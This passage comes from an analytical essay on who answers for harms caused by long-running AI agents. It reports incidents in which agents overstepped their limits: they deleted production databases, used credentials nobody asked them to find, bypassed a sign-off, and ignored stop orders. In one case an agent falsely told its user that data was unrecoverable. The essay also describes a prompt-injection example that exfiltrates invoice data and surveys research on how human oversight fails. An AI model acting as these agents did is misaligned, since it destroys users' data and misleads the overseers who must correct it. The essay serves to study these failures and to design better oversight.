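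Porter and colleagues share the standard view that AI systems are not moral agents, so nobody can transfer a moral duty to one. They add that people and companies that talk as if they could transfer one may be evading their own duties.

Other philosophers deny that unpredictability creates a responsibility gap. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely on its own account, so whoever uses it lends it some of their own freedom and accepts responsibility before it does anything. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that the lift company might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. In another footnote, he argues that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not help to settle who is responsible, because it is no guarantee against errors.

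This dismissal is probably the weakest step in his argument. A company that knows three runs in a hundred will go wrong can't predict which three, but it knows enough to keep backups and hold outgoing letters for a day. If it does neither, people can blame it for failing to take these precautions without showing that it foresaw the particular harm.

If we accept that there is a gap in responsibility, it seems to matter more when the person harmed did not choose the risk. Matthias describes a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and in a sandstorm the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with many accidents. The vehicle's owners had chosen to take the risk, so one could reasonably worry about the lack of control and treat the lack of a culprit as a side issue.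 That view is less persuasive for the woman whose address leaked, because she gained nothing from the agent and never agreed to the risk. If everyone involved has a good excuse, it may seem that nobody even owes her an explanation.

These objections make the gap narrower than Matthias supposed. In the Hugging Face case, people made plenty of decisions that are open to criticism. The remaining gap consists of harms that occur even though everyone took reasonable care, and long runs will probably produce more of them.

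### Answering without being at fault

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* tries to close this remaining gap with strict moral answerability, an idea that one of its authors, Maximilian Kiener, developed earlier. It applies to the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. If the agent causes a kind of harm that her role required her to guard against, she must give an account of herself, even if she did nothing wrong. The word "strict" comes from law, where it describes offences that require neither intention nor negligence.

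The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for their conduct only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which nobody has when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that a person who has no chance to react at the moment of the harm may have had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. A principal has this earlier chance whenever she sets the agent's limits, decides when it must stop and ask, or reviews its work. The IT manager couldn't foresee a letter to this particular former husband, but she could foresee that an agent with access to customer addresses might disclose some of them, and she could guard against that. So she owes the woman an answer. If her precautions were reasonable, the answer will be a good one and nobody should blame her.

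The paper also argues that holding one party more responsible doesn't make the others less responsible. If the agent ignored a limit that the IT manager had set properly, the company that supplied the agent must answer too, and each of them must answer in full. The likely difficulty is then that too many people owe an explanation, and someone has to decide whom to ask first. The paper also says that people who can't properly oversee a high-risk agent should wait to use it until they can.

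Moral luck, in which our judgement of a person depends on things beyond her control, is a good test of this theory. Two companies might give the same agent the same permissions and carry out the same checks. The first company's agent wrongly merges the records of a couple who still live together, and the letter does no harm. The second company's agent makes the same mistake with the woman and her former husband. Only the second company will have to explain itself, although it was no more careless than the first.

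The paper argues in response that a principal is answerable however things turn out, and that luck affects only whether she has a justification, an excuse or neither. Accepting some luck is, on this view, part of taking on a role. This is convincing as long as the principal owes only an explanation, since the injured woman's claim to one is much stronger than the unlucky company's claim to be left alone. It is less convincing once a dismissal or a fine depends on the answer, because people who know that a letter reached the wrong man will easily decide that the precautions were inadequate. Strict answerability also doesn't determine who should compensate the woman, which the paper deliberately leaves open.

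A more serious limitation for long runs is that the paper excludes cases with several principals or several interacting agents. Even the hearing-aid company has an administrator who gave the instruction, an IT manager who set the permissions, and a main agent with a helper. The theory explains well why someone must answer when nobody is at fault, but it doesn't yet explain how responsibility is shared among several people and agents.

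### Whom ordinary people blame

Judges and juries often rely on common sense about causes, so it matters how laypeople assign them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. All participants read a fictional story about the hacking of bank accounts, in which a person and an AI both played a part. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

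In the first experiment, 50 participants judged a story in which a user asks an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides by itself to hack a bank. They scored the AI 80 for causation and the user 42. The second experiment, with about 160 participants, used versions of the story that varied how much the AI decided. The fifth, with 160 new participants, repeated two of these versions but described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. The mean scores depended heavily on which story participants were given.

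| Version of the story | Causation: AI | Causation: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User sets the goal, AI chooses to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |
| User sets the goal, AI described as two parts | 69 (model), 78 (tool) | 25 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | 28 |

People blame an AI much more when it chooses the means to a goal. Letting it choose the goal as well makes no significant difference. In a run that lasts for days, the agent chooses almost all the means, so the public may well put most of the blame on it, even though it is the only party that can't bear blame.

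Participants also judged the same act differently depending on who performed it. In the third experiment, with 160 participants, the human and the AI swapped roles. An AI that hacked the bank on a person's orders had scored 62 for causation, but a person who hacked it on an AI's orders scored 84. When the AI only asked for money and the person chose to hack the bank, the person scored over 90 and the AI under 30.

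The fourth experiment, again with 160 participants, added the AI's developer. In one version the developer had ignored worrying test results, and in the other it had skipped the tests. The developer scored around 80 for causation in both, although it was far removed from the hacking. Including the developer lowered the user's scores, especially where the user had only asked for money, but barely changed the AI's. These findings need some caution because the paper's results paragraph for this experiment repeats the text of the next one, and the reported group sizes in the second and third experiments do not add up.

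Carro and Lagnado see their results as evidence against the responsibility gap, because participants continued to hold humans responsible even when the AI acted independently. But Matthias claimed that blaming people would be unjust, not that they would stop blaming one another, and a survey can't settle whether the blame is just. The experiments also provide little direct evidence about long runs. All five use a single dramatic crime, the first experiment's story doesn't mention how long the AI worked or whether anyone was watching it, and the version in which the user orders the hacking calls him "malicious", which may have raised his scores.

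The two-part version is the most relevant to long runs. The user did exactly what he had done before, yet his causation score fell from 51 to 25 and his blame score from 50 to 28. Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups separately, so some of the drop could reflect differences between the participants. But if the effect is real, a defendant could make the person who started the run look less responsible by truthfully describing the agent as a chain of models, tools and helpers.

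## How much time do people have to intervene, and is it shrinking?

People can prevent a harm only if the intervention window is longer than their response time, which has four parts:

window > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop

The time available to intervene starts at the first visible sign of a problem, even if nobody is watching, so most of it may pass before someone who checks on an agent once a day notices anything. A rule to stop the agent first and investigate afterwards shortens the response, because people don't have to understand the problem before they act.

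### A nine-second deletion and a five-week intrusion

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental firms. According to the founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it came across a login that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single delete command to Railway, which hosted the database. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

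If the delete command was the first visible sign of trouble, people had at most nine seconds to intervene. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast by ordinary standards but was far too late to stop the deletion. The agent's search for a key was arguably an earlier sign, since nobody had asked it to look for one. Crane does not report how long the search took, and probably only someone watching live would have noticed it.

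The window was so short because one of Railway's commands had no delay. In the host's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion by direct command took effect at once. By 1 May, when Railway (2026) announced the change to its customers, both routes allowed 48 hours. With that delay, Crane's ten minutes would have been more than enough. But the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so the 48 hours would have run out on Sunday, and a company that noticed nothing until Monday would have been too late to undo it.

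The deletion also turned out to be reversible. Crane believed the backups were gone too, so the company went back to a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings while customers were arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the database, but the rental firms had already lost their Saturday to the disruption.

An intrusion can leave much more time to intervene. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts a campaign in which a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. A person directed this attack, so it was not an autonomous run, but it shows that the time to intervene depends on who is watching. Someone who could see the whole campaign and recognised it after a week would still have had four weeks to warn other owners. The owner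 of a single device had only the time between the attacker's first login and the damage, perhaps a few hours.

Having a long time to intervene doesn't help if nobody recognises the warning sign. OpenAI's agents started their message board more than two days before they took data from Hugging Face, and staff later needed only a few hours to stop the runs.

### What makes the window short

The most obvious reason people can have little time to intervene is the speed of a single action. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, even though he had told it not to proceed without his approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The only figure for how long the deletion took comes from the agent, which wrote that it had "destroyed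 months of work in seconds".

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he would not have tried, so a false report from an agent can keep people from intervening while they still have time. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones. This makes reaction speed less important, because an agent working on a test database can destroy only test data.

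Amazon's December 2025 outage, which involved the coding agent Kiro, is harder to interpret. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours, but neither Amazon nor the Financial Times has published how long people had to intervene between Kiro's choice and the deletion.

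Amazon rejects the newspaper's explanation and blames a person for setting up access controls incorrectly. It says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that no customer asked about the interruption. It also says the safeguards it added afterwards include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' claim that Kiro had bypassed a two-person sign-off. On either account, tighter permissions would have prevented the outage without anyone having to react in time.

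When many agents work in parallel, harm accumulates faster and people have less time to intervene. Suppose the hearing-aid company can repair at most 600 wrong merges by hand. One agent that makes ten wrong merges an hour reaches that limit in 60 hours. Twenty agents working at the same rate reach it in three.

Parallel work also divides people's attention. NeuronFeed, summarising a research paper by OpenAI, reports that the company's heaviest internal users generate more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Someone who spent a full eight-hour day watching these agents could give each hour of agent work at most eight minutes.

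The time to intervene may also be short because no single action looks wrong. The best-documented example is from 2012, well before the current generation of agents. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that a technician had forgotten to copy new software to one of eight servers. On 1 August, incoming orders activated an obsolete function on that server, which kept sending small orders without counting how many the exchanges had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Knight accepted the commission's order without admitting or denying the findings.

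One of these small orders would probably have looked like normal trading. To see the fault, someone had to compare the orders leaving the program with the orders that had entered it, and Knight had no such check. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system automatically sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight therefore had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the bad trades began, but it had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

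Once the market opened, senior staff noticed a large and unusual position building up, but they lost time trying to understand it. The account mixed positions from several sources, and the monitoring tool ran late and did not show the limits that the account was breaking. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then developed the same fault. A rule to disconnect first would have allowed staff to stop the losses before they understood the fault.

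Sometimes people respond quickly but the stop command fails. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her email. It began deleting her inbox instead. Krebs on Security describes screenshots in which she orders it to stop by instant message. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote (Fortune, 2026), and she had to run to the computer where it was working. By then she had already noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do, so most of her response time was spent getting the agent to stop.

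In *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent*, Barrientos attributes the agent's behaviour to compaction, in which the harness summarizes earlier steps. The expert's instruction apparently dropped out of the summary, like the one about privacy flags in the database example.

Crane mentions a similar failure from December 2025, when a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. Crane was angry with Cursor when he wrote this, but he also reports that a member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug. A typed instruction works only if the agent reads and follows it. Revoking the agent's access or shutting down its machine does not depend on the agent, so it is a better basis for estimating how long a stop will take.

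### Why a longer run may not give people more time

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an employee's experiment in which a coding agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The agent started with an empty project, so it had little to destroy. If a similar agent had access to a live database and deleted it in the 24th hour without any earlier warning sign, people would have no more time to react than they would in a one-minute run.

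Long runs give people more time to catch slow harms. The hearing-aid company's agent adopted its bad matching rule on Monday, and no letter went out until Thursday. But a 25-hour run includes a night, and a chance to intervene that arises at two in the morning may pass before anyone starts work. The person who comes in at nine also has to read hours of the agent's work before she can tell whether a strange result matters.

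The longer an agent runs, the more often people may also have very little time to intervene. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through the company's public interface. About 0.8% of them appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to the 20,000 rounds of work in the database example, the agent would take about 160 irreversible actions in a week, or almost one an hour.

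This is only a rough illustration. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where people can often undo a change. An agent that sends letters or payments would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions. Most irreversible actions are harmless, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will cause harm.

### How long agents work between human turns

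The same Anthropic study contains some of the best public data on how long agents work alone. It measured turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and that length barely changed over several months.

The longest turns did get longer between late September 2025 and early January 2026. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, to about 42 minutes in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic suggests that the fall may be due to a rapid influx of new users and the return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The earlier rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models appeared, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious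 tasks contributed to it along with better models.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each human prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. The average was about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. The study excludes non-interactive use, in which software starts the agent and no person takes turns with it, though Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. Unattended runs are most likely to be in this excluded group, so both studies may miss many of the cases that matter most here.

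*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises data from 13.5 million sessions with coding agents. The median session lasted 4.2 minutes, but a small number of very long sessions raised the mean to 62.6 minutes. A session can include many human turns, so these figures do not show how long the agents worked alone.

Time between human turns counts toward the response time, not the window. If a user looks only at the end of a 45-minute turn, and a warning sign appears at a random moment during it, the user sees it more than 22 minutes later on average. Many users watch more closely than that. But the median turn, at 45 seconds, is still five times as long as the PocketOS deletion took, so a person who looks only between turns could easily miss a harm that fast.

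METR's time horizon, a different measure, is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's February study quotes an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

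A model with a five-hour horizon may run for much less than five hours, since it can work much faster than a person. METR (2026) notes that its agents work without any human input in tests, while people who use coding tools often check in. The horizon therefore indicates how much work people could hand over, but not how much they do hand over or how quickly a mistake becomes irreversible.

### Is the window shrinking?

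None of these studies measures intervention windows, so nobody can yet show that the windows are shrinking. Researchers would need to record when the first sign appeared and when the harm became irreversible, in comparable incidents over several years. The known incidents can't replace such a record because people hear about them when they are dramatic or the victim has a large audience, and two of the four recent cases, the Amazon outage and the Meta inbox, have no public figure for the window. Very short windows also existed long before AI agents. An engineer could delete a database with one command, and Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes.

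There is better evidence that people are looking less often, at least in some kinds of work. The longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in about three months, despite the later dip. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. On its public interface, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones. Anthropic treats these percentages as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a human who was not there. They compare kinds of task and do not show a change over time, but if people give agents more complex tasks, they will probably be involved in a smaller share of the work.

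The rest of the case for shrinking windows is an inference. Faster models and more parallel agents should make harm accumulate faster if permissions and safeguards stay the same, but these often change after an accident. For example, Railway took about a week to lengthen the window for one kind of deletion from seconds to two days, without slowing any agent.

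## Can a human supervisor use the window, and is it fair to blame them?

Even when there is time to stop an agent, someone has to recognise that it needs stopping. The most common safeguard makes the agent ask a person before it takes certain actions. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. But the users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. Claude usually presents a plan before it starts work, but it can request permission to run single commands hundreds of times a day, often when the user is busy with something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says people then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it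 calls approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, sees the same weakness.

Many users eventually turn off approval requests. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's research, people with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong, which is sensible if they can tell when something is wrong.

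### What people catch when they supervise

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each tester's coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

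Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic checker the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people probably check commands more carefully when their own work could be destroyed. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is close to the task its testers did so badly.

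People did much better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

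Another group in the study wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked about 20 percentage points less. Four in five of their rules required the assistant to ask, and when it asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control.

The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% may be partly due to how often problems appeared. Yan's participants faced a questionable action in more than a third of their decisions, which probably kept them alert. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to ordinary work with an agent. Yan's assistant also described its actions in plain language, which is easier to judge than a shell command.

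People also miss errors when they check finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect, although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with agents made no measurable difference.

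In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, 12 employees of a technology company used it to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

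The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a new test, 12 people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. In an earlier round, participants often defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's steps looked reasonable. These groups were small, but *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people supervising agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights, also found that plausible plans easily mislead users about how much to trust an agent.

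### Why supervision gets worse with use

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and argues that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

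One of these abilities is vigilance, staying alert for a problem that rarely comes. Dissanayake and colleagues saw signs that it fades quickly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after one the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the exact rate is unreliable. One person the researchers interviewed beforehand described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked.

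Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Even experienced developers can have this bias. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these developers treat an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Loss of skill takes longer. An administrator who has merged duplicate customer records by hand for years knows that records with the same surname and phone number often belong to a married couple. After a year of leaving the work to an agent, she may no longer think of this, and her successor may never learn it. Evidence that this happens to people who supervise agents is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and some of the research they cite is about other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

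Better agents won't necessarily make supervision easier. An agent that makes fewer mistakes gives its supervisor fewer reasons to look closely and less practice in recognising a mistake.

### When every step is allowed and the result is not

Even an attentive supervisor can approve a harmful action if the request shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and allowed the agent to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. Sending the file is wrong because its contents came from the raw invoice data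 several steps earlier, which the request doesn't show.

The supervisor judges each operation separately, but the harm comes from their combined effect. The hearing-aid company could have had the same problem. If the agent had asked the IT manager whether it could send corrected addresses to the mailing firm, she would have seen an approved recipient and a task she had set up herself.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each 12 requests, half of them unsafe. One group saw a short description of the action. A second saw the exact details, and a third also saw the user's original instructions and a full chronological log. The last group had the same information as the third, but the display grouped the relevant steps and showed what the action would do, for instance that the attachment contained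 raw invoice data.

People who saw only the short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The full log reduced this to 32.5% and the assembled version to 24.2%. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. The assembled version didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

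### Two hundred requests a day

These results suggest roughly what it would take to supervise an agent properly. Suppose an agent sends one person 200 requests a day, one of which is harmful. If the person worked at the median speed in Hossain and colleagues' study and made mistakes at the same rate, the day would look like this.

| What the person sees | Seconds per request | Time for 200 requests | Chance of catching the harmful one | Harmless requests refused |
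|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 | 54 minutes | 45% | 17 |
| Exact details | 23.4 | 1 hour 18 minutes | 57% | 20 |
| Full log | 38.6 | 2 hours 9 minutes | 68% | 25 |
| Assembled consequence | 33.2 | 1 hour 51 minutes | 76% | 28 |

With the full log, a supervisor spends more than a quarter of an eight-hour day checking requests and still misses the harmful one about one time in three. The supervisor also refuses 25 harmless requests, which someone then has to resolve. In practice, people may decide much faster. Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action took about 8 seconds per action, and at that speed a supervisor would get through all 200 requests in under half an hour.

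The table probably overstates the chance of catching the harmful request. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's test is a better model here because it had a single dangerous command. If the person catches a harmful request 17% of the time during the first 50 requests and 5% of the time after that, and the harmful one comes at a random point in the day, the chance of catching it is about 8%.

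If the agent makes the same mistake repeatedly, the supervisor has more chances to notice. With five harmful requests and an independent 8% chance of catching each one, she would catch at least one about a third of the time. But the chances are not independent, because someone who believes a wrong merge is correct will probably approve the next one for the same reason. Fewer and better-placed requests would reduce her workload, but they wouldn't help her recognise a mistake that looks reasonable.

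### What a supervisor needs

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a field study by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, followed a team in a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether agents can do ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires a supervisor to know what the agent can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control its permissions and direction, and be able to intervene in time. They found that the builders of agents tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, but neglect knowledge and observation, without which a supervisor can't tell when to intervene.

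One of the laboratory's tasks asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have calculated each fly's average and then averaged those, but it used one fly to stand for the whole group. By luck, this fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the result. A supervisor who checked only the answer would have approved a method that could fail badly on the next set of flies.

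In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. Some programming languages number list items from 0 and others from 1. If the agent overlooks this when it moves data between them, every label shifts by one video frame, and the resulting graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher did a quick visual check for gross errors. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lines tracing them should move in opposite directions. He needed to know how flies walk to do this, and the check would still not reveal a one-frame shift.

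Longer records don't solve the problem by themselves. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a 7,230-word log while answering a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. An agent that works for a week would produce far more.

The laboratory study is weaker evidence about supervising an agent while it works, because the team ran test tasks and examined the results afterwards. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so their agreement is not independent support. But the four requirements fit the earlier cases well. The hearing-aid company's IT manager had control but lacked timely observation. OpenAI's on-call staff in June had observation, but they may not have had control.

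None of this matters if an agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls such a request "notification rather than control".

### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the nearest human protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

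The best-known example of a human supervisor taking the blame is probably a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

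The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and failed to predict her path. It identified the danger of a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Vasquez had been looking at her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked after it.

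The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and for not guarding against the complacency that automation produces. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. It banned operators from using their phones, but rarely checked its recordings of them.

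Uber told investigators that it relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency. It settled with members of Herzberg's family, later expressed regret and said it had improved its safety programme. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

It is fair to blame Vasquez for some of this, because her job was to watch the road and she chose to look at a phone. But Uber's choices left her alone watching an automated car for hours with little support, and only she was convicted of a crime. People who supervise agents often have a stronger excuse than she did. Anyone looking through the windscreen could have told that a woman was crossing the road, but someone who opens the 150th request of the day may see an ordinary command with nothing visibly wrong.

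### Does it help to name a supervisor?

One could reply that a company should still name one supervisor for an agent and give her the power to stop it. Unlike agents, people respond to consequences, so removing the supervisor's responsibility might leave nobody with a reason to pay attention. Naming her also saves time. When OpenAI's staff decided to let the run continue on 27 June, it wasn't clear who could have stopped it, and a person with that duty might have asked harder questions.

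This is a good argument if the supervisor really has the authority. Passi and Singh also want companies to specify who can halt an agent and withdraw its access, and to give those people the time, training and expertise the job requires. But the threat of blame can improve a supervisor's work only where the supervisor is able to do better. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, and 86% still approved the dangerous command. If most competent people would have missed the same thing, the person on duty is punished mostly for bad luck.

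Effort seems to make some difference. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair. A supervisor who has time to check and doesn't use it deserves some blame, but one who has to get through 200 requests in a morning can reasonably blame whoever gave her that workload.

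Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share responsibility for oversight. This is fairer than leaving it all to the user, but it could bring back the problem of many hands. A company can avoid this by naming both the manager who sets the workload and permissions and the supervisor who approves requests, so that each answers for different decisions.

The company could also test whether its supervisor has a realistic chance of catching dangerous requests. It could occasionally insert harmless imitations, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and count how many its staff refuse. If staff catch one in twenty and the company changes nothing, it would be hard to justify blaming the supervisor when a real dangerous request gets through.

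## What must be recorded so that a run can be traced to the people behind it?

When a supervisor approves a request, the software has to record what her screen showed and how long she had to read it. Both help determine whether it is fair to blame her if the request was bad, and she probably won't remember either a month later. To trace a run, investigators also need a record of what the agent did, some assurance that nobody has edited the record since, and a link from the agent to a person or organisation that can answer for it.

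*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their work automatically and in detail, which is an advantage over human employees. But it adds that visibility into agents is still limited, partly because they work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring. A company therefore has to decide what it will want to know about a run before the run starts.

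### What a log entry should contain

Suppose the mailing helper at the hearing-aid company sends a batch of corrected addresses on Wednesday afternoon. A usable log entry might look like this.

| What the log records | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 11,482; Wednesday, 14:07:32 |
| Agent and model | Mailing helper 2, started by the main agent; model version 4.1 |
| Instruction | "Tidy the customer database", version 1, from the sales administrator, Monday 09:02 |
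| Authority | IT manager to main agent to mailing helper; may send address updates until Friday 17:00 |
| Message received | From the main agent, entry 11,460: "Send these 640 updates" |
| Action | Sent 640 address updates to the mailing firm |
| Result | Accepted; receipt 88213 |
| Approval | None required |
| Fingerprints | Previous entry 7be2…; this entry c40d… |

An investigator can work backwards from this entry, using the message number to find the main agent's list of addresses and earlier entries to trace that list to Monday's matching rule. She can also use the receipt number to check the entry against the mailing firm's own records. The authority line shows that the IT manager had permitted transfers of this kind, though the manager may never have seen these addresses.

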